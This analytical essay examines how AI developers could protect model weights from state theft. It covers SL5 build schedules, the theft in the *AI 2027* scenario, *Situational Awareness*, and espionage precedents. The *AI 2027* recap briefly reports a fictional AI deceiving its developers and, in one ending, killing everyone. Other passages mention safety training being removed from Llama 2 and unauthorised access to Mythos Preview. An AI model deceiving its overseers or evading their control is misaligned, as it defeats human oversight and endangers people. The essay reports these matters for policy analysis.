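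Official guidance is at an early stage. NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) as a draft in July and invited comments until 25 September. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a legal briefing, the final version may become part of government purchasing rules. Until then, owners largely decide how to protect their buildings, as Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports. A site designed this year could open before any official standard applies to it.

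IAPS argues that including security features from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding them later, and sometimes the only option. This is plausible, especially for chips and shielding, but IAPS gives no figures. The Security Industry Association (2025) puts security budgets at about 5 per cent of a data centre's construction cost, and says that builders under pressure often cut security first and pay for it later in retrofits. Those budgets cover conventional items such as cameras and access readers, so the figure is of little use for estimating the cost of SL5. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that parts for one kind of retrofit would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of the cluster, but the estimate comes from a three-week study and assumes that inspectors can tolerate some leakage.

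Neither percentage can be used to compare building SL5 in with adding it later. Both also leave out the time the computers spend switched off, which may be the largest cost of a retrofit. For example, a $10 billion cluster with a useful life of five years costs about $167 million a month if the cost is spread evenly, so a three-month closure would waste $500 million before the owner paid for any building work.

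Some retrofits may achieve little however much they cost. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) worked through the design of an AI data centre that could resist attacks by a state, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose site has "limited upside". They instead removed functions, leaving a site with fixed software, no networking and very few people. RAND accepts similar restrictions in its design for running trained models, and recommends that interested organisations start detailed design and prototyping. Training needs a more flexible site, so both designs are poor guides to how long it would take to protect a whole AI company.

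### A worked schedule

The durations in the following schedule are invented for illustration. All the preparatory tasks start in month 0, and installation can begin only when the building, chips, staff and suppliers are ready. The last column shows what happens if the chip maker leaves out one required feature and the next suitable chip arrives twelve months later.

| Task | Duration in months | Planned finish | Finish if chips are late |
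|---|---|---|---|
| Access lists and approval rules | 3 | Month 3 | Month 3 |
| Staff recruitment and vetting | 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Supplier checks | 15 | Month 15 | Month 15 |
| Building design and construction | 24 | Month 24 | Month 24 |
| Chip design and manufacture | 30, or 42 if late | Month 30 | Month 42 |
| Installation | 4 | Month 34 | Month 46 |
| Testing and repairs | 2 | Month 36 | Month 48 |

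One missing feature delays completion from month 36 to month 48, even though every other preparatory task finishes on time. The building is ready 18 months before its chips arrive, so paying the builders to work faster would only leave it empty for longer. The developer would lose the same year if the chip maker took no longer than planned but the developer waited twelve months to send it the requirements.

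Some slow work can wait. Under the original plan, the developer needs its vetted staff in month 30, so it could start the twelve-month vetting in month 18. Starting at once would create extra work, because the standard calls for new checks every 13 months on people with the highest clearance. Staff who passed in month 12 would be due for another check in month 25, before they had anything to guard. A cautious developer would still start somewhat before month 18 in case recruitment went badly.

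If the developer uses existing chips and spends 20 months restricting them to approved operations, the building becomes the slowest item and the project finishes in month 30, six months sooner than planned. To justify this, the developer would have to show that its guards, walls and staff checks could make up for chips that do not resist physical attack.

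## What part does weight theft play in short-timeline scenarios?

In two widely discussed forecasts of rapid AI progress, a model worth stealing exists before any developer has finished a security programme that takes years. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025, describes the theft in a dated narrative. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) argues that the same danger calls for action. In both, theft matters mainly because it shrinks the American lead over China, which leaves the leading developer less time to make its AI safe.

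### The theft in *AI 2027*

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2026 OpenBrain's security is at SL2. Its model Agent-1 helps researchers improve the company's algorithms 50 per cent faster than they could without AI. Anyone who stole the weights could speed up their own research by nearly as much. Before Agent-1, the most damaging theft would have been of algorithmic insights.

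By mid-2026 OpenBrain has reached SL3, which is not enough to protect against states. China has about 12 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and DeepCent's models are about six months behind. The Chinese leadership starts merging the country's AI companies into one effort, and its intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They think they may succeed only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. They can steal Agent-1 now, or wait for a better model and risk finding it too well protected.

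In AI 2027, China waits to steal OpenBrain's model weights until the company has a stronger model. By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. The company keeps the model from the public, but Chinese spies on its staff know what it can do. In February OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the US government, where officials are most interested in its hacking skills. The president decides against nationalising the company and only adds security requirements to its defence contract. China steals the weights before the new requirements can help. One of OpenBrain's AI monitors detects an unusual transfer, and the company alerts the White House.

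The government then adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage, because 40 per cent of China's AI computing power is already at a heavily protected, air-gapped site.

Dean, a co-author, set out the schedule behind the story in his supplement. The table gives his security levels for weights and his research speeds, which are how many times faster each side makes progress than it would without AI. The last column, calculated from those speeds, estimates how much earlier the American company had reached China's current speed, assuming steady percentage growth between the dates.

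| Date | US level | Chinese level | US research speed | Chinese research speed | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 7 months |
| December 2026 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 8 months |
| April 2027 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 month |
| August 2027 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 10 | 2 months |
| December 2027 | 5 | 5 | 1,000 | 200 | 2 months |

From January 2027, OpenBrain has a model worth stealing in a top-priority operation, but it doesn't reach SL5 until December, so it is exposed for about eleven months. The theft happens in the second month. Even with government help and superhuman AI, OpenBrain reaches SL5 too late to prevent it, because the emergency effort starts in earnest only after the theft.

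The theft helps cut China's lag from about eight months to one, before it settles near two. China is also pooling its researchers and chips, which explains part of the change. Scott Alexander, another co-author, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that China steals the weights and "maintains near-parity". That describes the lag in months better than the gap in ability. China's research runs at 80 per cent of the American speed in April but only 20 per cent by December, because two months is a long time when progress is that fast.

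The most important decision in the story comes later in 2027, when OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their AI is deceiving them and the company has to choose between slowing down and continuing. Slowing down looks dangerous because China is only a few months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain continues and its AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, the company returns to a less capable model that people can monitor. The *AI 2027* summary lists the theft among its main lessons because it reduces the American lead and so increases the pressure to continue.

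### What the theft depends on

Weight theft matters in this scenario mainly because AI speeds up AI research. An ordinary stolen product loses value as its maker releases better ones, but a stolen AI research assistant helps the thief build the next model, so one theft can affect months of later progress. If AI did little for research, China would gain a strong hacking tool and a good chatbot, but it would soon fall behind again.

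The assumed lead of about six months gives China a reason to steal OpenBrain's weights. If the lead were only a few weeks, Chinese agencies would be using what may be their only chance on a model that DeepCent could soon build itself. The lead also gives OpenBrain a reason to protect itself. Dean expected American companies to care little about security in 2025 and more in 2026, when a lead in AI-assisted research could start to compound.

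Dean also assumed that about 1,000 employees at a leading American developer worked with the weights in their daily research. He thought this kept companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 at the end of 2024, though Google might already have been at level 3. Separately, he assumed that about 0.5 per cent of staff with access to important research secrets were spies or acting under pressure, roughly the rate he took from the Manhattan Project. At that rate, Nevo's calculation for a group of trusted employees puts the chance that everyone is loyal at 0.7 per cent for 1,000 people and 61 per cent for 100. In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain gets down to 100 people with access to its latest secrets only in December 2027, when AI has taken over much of the research. A company that still needed its researchers could not cut access that far.

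In Dean's November 2024 poll of a security workshop, 21 of 27 respondents (78 per cent) agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78 per cent is the share who agreed rather than an estimate of the probability of theft, since someone who put the chance at 55 per cent could agree as readily as someone who put it at 95. The statement also covers any frontier model, and its deadline is almost three years after the story's date of February 2027. The poll is fair evidence that people in the field expected a theft at some point, but weak evidence about whether they expected one that early.

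### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner worked on AI safety at OpenAI before publishing *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people, could plausibly arrive by 2027. His chapter *Lock Down the Labs* argues that American developers were not preparing to protect AGI.

He conceded that China would gain little from stealing the model weights of the time, such as GPT-4's. He most feared that China would steal a model that could automate AI research, just before such models began to improve AI very quickly. China could then start the same process even if it had been far behind. The American lead would vanish, and both sides would have reason to skip safety work. *AI 2027* describes a milder outcome, in which the American company keeps a small lead after the theft.

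Aschenbrenner predicted that developers would leak key algorithmic breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, or between June 2025 and June 2026, which is the most precise date in the chapter. He was vaguer about weights. He thought the infrastructure to protect them "probably takes many years of lead times", and concluded that a crash effort had to begin immediately if AGI might be three or four years away.

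The conclusion depends on how long "many years" is. If it is more than four, an effort begun in June 2024 would also have finished after AGI arrived, unless the emergency shortened the work considerably. Aschenbrenner gave no figure for the normal or the shortened lead time. He did say that developers who were not ready would have to press ahead and let China take the result, or pause until the security work was done and perhaps lose their lead.

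He also doubted that companies could do the work alone. An unnamed security expert he cited estimated that even if companies made an all-out effort to protect the weights, China could probably still steal them if that were its highest priority. Reducing the risk below 10 per cent would take something like a government project. But Aschenbrenner thought that China did not yet take AGI seriously enough to try its hardest, so he argued that developers had to stay ahead of Chinese espionage as it grew, starting with protection against ordinary industrial spying. In *AI 2027*, China's leadership makes a similar shift in mid-2026, when it commits to AI.

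Critics questioned both the dates and the effect of publishing such an argument. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) objected that the case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that treating AI as a national security matter helps create the dangerous race that Aschenbrenner described. This bears on the motive for theft, though it makes theft no less feasible, because a government that becomes convinced AI will decide the balance of power has more reason to steal it.

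### Would China steal only once?

A detailed scenario can show that its dates, motives and resources fit together without an impossible step, but not how probable the series of events is. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but detailed ones give people something specific to examine. When they published *AI 2027*, Lifland and his co-authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

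Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose the theft in *AI 2027* needs five things: research-accelerating AI arrives on time, the developer is still at SL3, the government does not step in first, China tries, and it succeeds. If each has a 70 per cent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 17 per cent. These numbers are invented. The chance of some theft would be higher, because it could also happen in other ways.

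Consistency is easier to test, and readers of *AI 2027* have tried to test it. In an online discussion, one reader thought it naive to suppose that a state with spies inside the company would steal the weights only once or twice. The reader also asked about distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy some of its ability without its weights. One of the scenario's authors replied that a second theft was very plausible and that the choice had been a toss-up. The team chose one theft mainly because a second would take longer to carry out and benefit China less.

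Both reasons depend on file size. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-3, takes up about 10 terabytes. After the first theft, the company closes many of the fast connections out of its data centres, so copying the whole file out would take more than three months, at an average of about 1.3 megabytes per second. China is only two or three months behind at that point, so DeepCent might already have an equally good model by the time the copy was complete. A long operation would also give American intelligence agencies more opportunity to discover it.

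Another participant, who had commented on the scenario before publication, later came to expect a second theft. Developers were moving towards smaller models that relied more on reinforcement learning, and thieves might be able to compress what they took. Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the three months to about three weeks, and the stolen model would still be well ahead of China's own. This participant still thought a single theft possible. OpenBrain has only three main models before it reaches SL5, so two thefts would give China most of them.

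The reply also raises a problem for the story's account of the first theft. Dean named restricting fast connections out of data centres as the main challenge in reaching level 3, and his schedule has OpenBrain at level 3 by December 2026. Yet after February 2027 the company still has many such connections to close. If a relatively cheap limit on outgoing data can make a second theft unattractive, the same limit a few months earlier might have prevented or delayed the first. The story therefore supports limiting outgoing data early more than it supports reaching full SL5 by a certain date.

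### How the forecasts have fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, found that measurable AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. It did not grade the scenario's security levels or the expected theft. In the scenario, the theft happens 22 months after the scenario was published. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a model like Agent-2 would take roughly 34 months and arrive around February 2028.

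A later date would make a developer safer only if it used the extra time to improve its security instead of waiting for its own Agent-2 to arrive. Security work that depends on buildings and chips does not slow down when AI research does, so steady work would leave the developer better protected by then. The delay is also uncertain, since the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the forecasters' timelines had become slightly shorter.

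The little evidence on security levels fits the forecast for 2025. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were between SL2 and SL3, which is close to Dean's figure of level 2 for December, though neither comes from an inspection.

The forecast was less accurate about American competition. In *AI 2027*, other companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project found in early 2026 that the leading American developers were at most about two months apart. A state that could not break into the best-protected developer could therefore steal a nearly equal model from another. This makes theft easier than in the story and weakens the argument that China would stop after one theft. It also means one company could not protect the American lead by hardening its security if the others did not.

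The assumed gap between the two countries has held up better. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, put the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind the best American ones. But there is little public sign of the single national project that China starts in mid-2026 in *AI 2027*. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls* reported that DeepSeek's chief executive told investors, in comments leaked in July, that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. Huawei's chips were still going to many companies, whereas in *AI 2027* more than 80 per cent of new chips go to one site. China could be preparing a central project in secret, but it would be doing so while its best-known developer was short of chips.

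American officials and companies mostly attribute China's position to methods other than weight theft. Anthropic's *2028 AI Leadership* blames loopholes in export controls and large-scale distillation. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, reported that three American security agencies had given a similar warning about distillation. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in November that much of China's apparent progress came from abilities extracted from American models. However, Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Transformer pointed out that outsiders don't know how much of a leading Chinese model's ability comes from distillation rather than its developers' own work. If distillation is as important as these sources claim, *AI 2027* paid too little attention to it, and China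 can stay close without risking the weight theft that is central to that scenario.

Alper reported for Reuters in autumn 2026, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that few thefts of model weights were known. Congressman Ro Khanna had just asked five leading American developers for records of any attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights, which suggests that even Congress did not have complete information.

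In the best-documented insider case, prosecutors accused Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of taking more than 1,000 confidential files on the company's AI infrastructure, rather than model weights, while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. According to The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon*, the indictment dates his uploads of the files from May 2022 to May 2023, and Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023. OpenBrain, by contrast, notices the theft of its weights almost at once. A transfer of weights would be easier to spot, but the Ding case gives some reason to doubt that a developer would always find out so quickly.

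*Situational Awareness* has a mixed record too. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* (2026), whose author disclosed substantial help from an AI model, rated three of its predictions as on track and one as wrong, and left four undecided, including AGI by 2027. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting lead. In mid-2026 the best downloadable Chinese models were about three to six months behind. The scorecard concluded that securing weights would delay China from gaining an ability but would not prevent it permanently. Aschenbrenner might answer that the best models are still private, and that a few months could be decisive if AI began to improve itself quickly.

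His prediction about leaks is harder to judge. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and China was still close behind, as he would have expected if American secrets had leaked. But Chinese developers could also have stayed close through distillation, smuggled chips and their own inventions, so the size of the gap doesn't show whether secrets leaked.

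## What is the case for starting at once?

The case for hardening now does not depend on AGI by 2027, or on a theft as early as the one in *AI 2027*. It needs only a reasonable chance that a state will go after a model before the defences around it are ready. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Protection against a top-priority state operation takes years to build.
2. A model that needs such protection may exist sooner than that.
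3. A developer cannot undo the theft of its weights.
4. Money spent later cannot buy back the lost time.
5. Developers should therefore begin the slow parts before they know they will need them.

Nevo similarly wrote in 2025 that acting then would let security develop alongside dangerous capabilities instead of after it was too late.

### How well the premises hold

Reaching all of SL5 takes years, but shortening an access list does not, so the case for starting at once applies only to the slow parts of protection.

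Evidence that the need may come sooner grew stronger in 2026. In April, Anthropic disclosed Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities it judged too dangerous for public release. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for IAPS, added that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities and that most frontier developers were still vulnerable to highly capable states. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from the same year, put the leading developers at roughly SL3. It also cited a British government assessment that AI abilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. At that pace, they would double nine times during a three-year building programme, though a model with twice the ability on a benchmark may not be twice as valuable to a spy agency.

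At least one likely attacker has noticed these models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that Chen Yixin, head of China's Ministry of State Security, had named Mythos and a version of GPT-5.5 for security work as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen was describing a threat to China, and his remarks do not show that stealing either model is among his ministry's top priorities. If it is, developers already need defenses against state attackers, and starting now could shorten the period of exposure but not prevent it.

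Outsiders who judge the need for hardening by public models will also tend to see it late. Acharya and Delaney point out in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them.

A developer cannot undo the theft of any model, but this matters much more for some models than for others. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's answer to the objection that a stolen model soon becomes outdated. He agreed that this mattered for economic competition, though he thought a theft might still give a country years of advantage. He worried more about a model that could help someone do something terrible, because it would remain just as dangerous after its developer had built a better one. By contrast, the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023 was permanent but not a major security event. Meta had been giving the model to almost anyone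 who asked, and planned to publish it anyway. The permanence of theft is therefore a reason to protect models with dangerous abilities or a large lead, but only a weak reason to give every model the same protection.

The claim about money is strongest for chips and other work that has to happen in sequence. A developer could still hire more builders or pay for substitutes, and superhuman AI of the kind in Dean's forecast could find software flaws quickly, but the developer would still have to wait for the building and the chip factory. As a partial fallback, Nevo proposed small pilot facilities for models that turn out, after training, to need the strongest protection. Those facilities would have to be built beforehand.

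The argument also depends on the premise that the protection would make a difference. Its supporters often leave this premise unstated, and some of RAND's experts doubted it.

### What past espionage shows

In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish gave two examples of states stealing American secrets that their owners had strong reasons to protect. In the first, China stole many of the plans for the F-35 fighter and built a similar aircraft. He said the US had spent more than $50 billion on the F-35's intellectual property alone. The attackers broke into less secure companies in the programme and used that access to reach others.

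Officials' statements from the time support a narrower claim, that the confirmed thefts were of less protected material. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's head of acquisitions, told the Senate in June 2013 that he was confident the classified material was well protected, but "not at all confident" about the unclassified material. According to Breaking Defense's *Top official admits F-35 stealth fighter secrets stolen* (2013), he said the thefts reduced the cost and time that rivals needed for their own designs. *Major U.S. Weapons Compromised By Chinese Hackers, Report Warns* (Martinez, Meek and colleagues, 2013) described a Pentagon advisory board's list of more than two dozen weapon systems whose designs Chinese hackers had at least partly compromised. Hackers took more F-35 data from an Australian contractor in 2016, but *Hackers Stole Restricted F-35 Data From an Australian Contractor*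 (Morris, 2017) reported that a spokesman for the programme said none of it was classified. Officials may not have known of, or admitted, every loss.

Ladish's other example is the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held background checks on government staff. His figure of 22 million records is about right, since Tom's Hardware's *House Oversight Committee Blames Former OPM Leadership* gives 21.5 million people. But a congressional investigation blamed OPM's leaders for neglecting basic security despite years of warnings, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*. FedSmith's *New report details the extent of damage done by OPM data breaches* (2016) quotes the investigators' view that required controls and a faster response could have significantly delayed the theft, and might have prevented it. The breach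 is therefore better evidence of institutional neglect than of states' ability to defeat good security.

The SolarWinds operation is a better test. In an account published by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo described how a group sponsored by Russian intelligence got into SolarWinds, whose software manages other organisations' networks. The attackers altered the system that assembled the software, so its developers saw their own clean code while customers received a version with a hidden way in. About 18,000 organisations installed it. The attackers chose more than 200 of them to explore by hand, including Microsoft, the Pentagon and the security firm FireEye, and had about 14 months before anyone noticed. Some of these victims took security seriously. Nevo cautioned, however, that the attackers could not reach all of the Pentagon's documents.

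*The AI Security Landscape*, by Lahav and Nevo, adds the case of Stuxnet, a malicious program that sabotaged nuclear centrifuges at an isolated site inside a mountain. Getting a small program into such a site is easier than getting terabytes out. The paper also explains that preparation can fail because defenders don't know an attack method exists. In 1985 a researcher published a way to read a computer's data from the radio signals it gives off. Governments had been using similar techniques since the Second World War, and for those four decades private companies could not defend themselves because they had never heard of the method.

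These cases show that ordinary corporate security is not enough against a determined state. They can't provide a success rate, because they are all known successes and nobody publishes a matching list of failures. They are also much weaker evidence about SL5, which none of the victims had. Nevo himself warned against fatalism, since better security raises the cost of an attack, so fewer groups can afford one.

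AI developers, like the fighter programme, can be breached through their suppliers. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts how an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Using a model is very different from taking its weights, but the weak point was again an outside company. Lahav and Nevo think AI companies have a harder task than a weapons site, because they are essentially startups whose product has to be reachable from anywhere in the world.

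The comparison fails in other respects. Many companies need parts of an aircraft's design, while a developer can keep its weights on a small number of machines. Part of a design or a personnel database is useful on its own, but a thief with half a weights file would rarely have a working model. Weights should therefore be easier to guard, but losing them would be worse. The F-35 data saved China's engineers time, but they still had to build an aircraft. Senators Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley told nine AI companies in April 2026 that stealing weights would be less like stealing a blueprint than stealing a finished product, in a letter printed in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026).

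The OPM breach also shows a risk of hardening too quickly. The American clearance form asks about debts, past relationships and foreign contacts, all useful for blackmail. The task force's SL5 standard tells developers to collect similar answers from their own staff. A developer that does so before it can protect the files gives spies another target.

### Why companies may spend too little

Nevo gives two reasons why a company might accept every premise of this argument and still decide to wait. First, much of the harm from a breach falls on people outside the company. His example is a foreign state that plants a hidden flaw in a model to exploit in a war, which does the developer no harm in peacetime. Second, a developer that spends heavily on security loses ground to competitors that do not.

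Theft works in a similar way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a $2 billion programme would cut the chance of a theft by 20 percentage points, and that a theft would cost the developer $5 billion and everyone else $45 billion. On average the programme would save the developer $1 billion and society as a whole $10 billion, so it would be worth the cost to society but not to the developer, which has to pay for it. The real split of losses depends on what the thief does. A state that sold cheap access to the stolen model would take the developer's customers, whereas one that used it secretly for espionage might cost the developer almost nothing.

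Ladish called the competitive side of the problem a "tragedy of the commons". He guessed, without claiming much precision, that SL5 would take roughly a third of an AI company's budget. A rival with the same budget but without SL5 would have 50% more to spend on everything else. Ladish thought existing incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but not to SL5.

Developers' promises and actions broadly fit that view. In 2025 Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security benchmark for comparable dangers. Anthropic has since gone further. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the company reported in February 2026 that it allowed only approved programs to run, an SL4 measure. It also limited outgoing data, but did so in the network, whereas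 SL4 requires limits in hardware.

A shortage of money does not convincingly explain the delay. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $380 billion in February, according to the same essay. Competition is not the whole explanation either, since OPM had no competitors and still ignored its auditors for years. Some of the delay may come from managers putting off unpleasant work whose benefits nobody will see.

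Shared rules could remove the disadvantage of hardening before competitors do. RAND studied seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, in which overseers enforce common standards. A similar rule for AI would stop American developers from gaining an advantage over one another through weaker security, but it would not bind their foreign rivals.

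### Theft and the freedom to be cautious

People who worry about AI safety have another reason to care about theft. They want developers to align their models, meaning to train them to do what people intend, and to restrict models that may not be aligned. A thief could remove both the training and the restrictions. Lahav made this point in his talk with Nevo, saying "you can't be safe if you're not secure". Ladish reported that his group had removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars.

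The safety of more capable models would depend even more on how careful their operators are. OpenAI once planned to have AI systems with roughly human ability do alignment research. Ladish pointed out that the same systems could work on making AI more powerful, and doubted that a state under enough pressure to steal a model would follow the original owner's safety plan. He expected the governments most willing to steal to be the least careful too.

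This is plausible, but nobody has been able to test it. A government can fear AI and still want it. Chen's September article listed six major risks from the technology, starting with the threat to China's political security. That suggests concern about what AI might do to the Communist Party's hold on power, but it is little evidence of how carefully his ministry would run a stolen model.

Theft could also make the original developer less careful. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and wants to spend three of those months testing a model before using it for further research. If the rival steals the model and is then only a month behind, the company will finish its tests two months behind, unless the rival also stops to test. The risk of theft alone may lead the company to shorten or skip the tests, since it cannot count on keeping its lead.

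But good security would only preserve the lead. The company would still have to choose to use it to proceed more cautiously, and domestic competition might prevent that. The leading American developers were at most about two months apart in early 2026, so a developer that paused for three months could have fallen behind even if nothing had been stolen. The safety argument is therefore strongest for a developer, or a group of developers acting together, with a substantial lead and a firm plan for using it.

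### Would this justify any precaution?

Critics can object that the same argument would justify every expensive precaution against every uncertain danger. Almost any disaster might arrive before the defences against it are ready, and many would be irreversible.

Supporters can reply that the argument for starting at once covers only measures with long lead times. A developer loses little by waiting to introduce a quick measure until the danger is clearer, but if it waits to give a chip maker its requirements, it may miss a whole generation of chips. The argument therefore doesn't apply to many burdensome measures, such as daily restrictions on researchers, which a developer could impose later.

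The reply does not show that the remaining measures are worth their cost, because some of the slowest are also the most expensive. Nevo expected full-scale SL5 facilities to need tens of billions of dollars. Suppose a year's delay adds a 5 per cent chance of a $100 billion theft that the protection would have prevented. The delay then costs $5 billion on average, which justifies spending $50 million on early chip specifications. But suppose there is an even chance that nobody will need a $20 billion facility, and one more year would settle the question. Building it now costs $20 billion, while waiting costs $15 billion on average ($10 billion for construction and $5 billion for the added risk). If the added chance of theft were one in a million, even the chip specifications would not be worth buying.

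The objection returns if someone treats the possible loss as practically unlimited, as people who fear human extinction may. Even a tiny probability of that loss would then justify almost any slow project, so limiting the argument to projects with long lead times would achieve little. Supporters of hardening would have to show that it reduces the danger more than other slow work, such as alignment research, which needs some of the same money.

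Some 2026 proposals mostly involve the less expensive parts of the slow work. Rosen and Covino asked the White House to speed up standards for secure data centres and research on tamper-resistant chips, and to start a small pilot for running models securely. According to the America First Policy Institute, a presidential memorandum in June directed national security agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI from foreign theft, which left developers to decide whether to take part.

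*Closing the AI Security Gap* goes further, invoking the precautionary principle to argue that high-risk models used inside a company should have protection equal to SL4 or better if they pose more risk than the company's best public model. It also asks developers to set dates for the security improvements they can already make. It recommends surveying staff about how stricter security would affect their work, on the grounds that proposals that ignore such costs are likely to produce more inertia.

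## What is the case for building security in stages?

People who favour building in stages agree that developers need better security, but they want each level to work before anyone pays for the next. They argue that strict security slows research and that SL5 might not stop a top-priority state operation anyway. Both arguments apply no matter how soon powerful AI arrives. Their arguments about the order of the work, immature technology and slow AI progress are much weaker if a model worth such an operation is only a few years away. Several of the clearest statements of these objections come from writers who want strong security themselves.

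### Closing gaps before adding levels

In 2024 RAND generally recommended that developers have mature, effective controls at one security level before investing in the next. It gave two reasons: cost and effort rise significantly with each level, and attackers can reach the weights by several separate routes. Spending more on blocking malicious code does not make up for a badly guarded building, and a thief who finds a second, less protected copy of the weights can ignore the defences around the first.

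A developer may protect its model weights better by defending every route to them than by concentrating on one. Suppose, for illustration, that a state can try four independent routes, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that all four attempts fail is 24 per cent (0.7^4). If the developer spends its whole budget on closing one route completely, that chance rises to 34 per cent (0.7^3). If spreading the same budget across all four routes would cut the chance of success on each to 10 per cent, the chance that every attempt fails rises to 66 per cent (0.9^4).

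Some basic measures also have to come first because advanced ones depend on them. At SL2, a developer gathers all copies of the weights onto a small number of monitored systems. Until then, a hardware limit on outgoing data protects only some of the copies. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run foundations matter because they let a security team see what is happening on its systems and add other protections.

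RAND made an exception for developers that need to climb several levels in a short time, such as a few years. They may have to start the advanced measures that take longest alongside the lower-level work. Advocates of hardening now can therefore cite the same advice as their opponents. A developer should use the exception if it expects to need SL5 in three years, but can follow the normal order if it expects to need it in ten.

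Starting the slow work early need not take many people away from the basics. The engineers who repair a login system are mostly not the ones who design shielded walls or negotiate with a chip maker. But the two kinds of work compete for money and senior managers' attention, so a developer could still neglect SL3 while it constructs its SL5 building.

### What strict security does to research

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, set out the argument based on security's drawbacks before rejecting its conclusion. He used "security doomer" for someone who thinks that developers cannot protect AI from sophisticated states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He thought the main drawback was lost speed, not spending on staff and equipment. Fewer employees can contribute to a project when access to the weights is restricted,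 and fewer can work on each problem when a company divides up knowledge about its models. A measure that halved the pace of research, or annoyed researchers so much that they all joined a competitor, would be untenable. Companies therefore tighten security gradually, doing as much as they think they can without harming their research too much.

*Implications of the AI Security Gap* (2025), by a member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, describes how tighter security would probably affect a researcher's day. The researcher has to wait for approval to run some experiments or use certain tools, and also when a false alarm locks the workspace. Limits on outgoing data rule out some experiments, especially in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The researcher also has fewer colleagues to consult and cannot freely use the newest models as assistants.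 Safety research may suffer more than other work because much of it consists of testing the most capable model available. The author still considers this a minor sacrifice for a company whose technology might cause extreme harm.

Estimates of the total cost are little more than impressions. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish put it at a third of a company's budget, but that was a guess. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, also expected SL5 to be very costly, but said it was relying on conversations with security people and did not know the details. RAND's experts gave widely varying estimates of what the strictest measures would cost. None of these sources measured how much SL4 or SL5 would slow a working AI company, though that figure would do the most to settle the argument.

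Even a modest slowdown could matter in a close race. A developer working at a hypothetical 80 per cent of its normal speed would take ten months to do eight months' work. That two-month delay would equal the largest gap between the leading American developers in early 2026. Short timelines strengthen this objection, because each lost month matters more when AI is improving quickly.

At least one developer has made a similar argument about its safety commitments in general. In February, Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The policy separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic feared that developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and more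 responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

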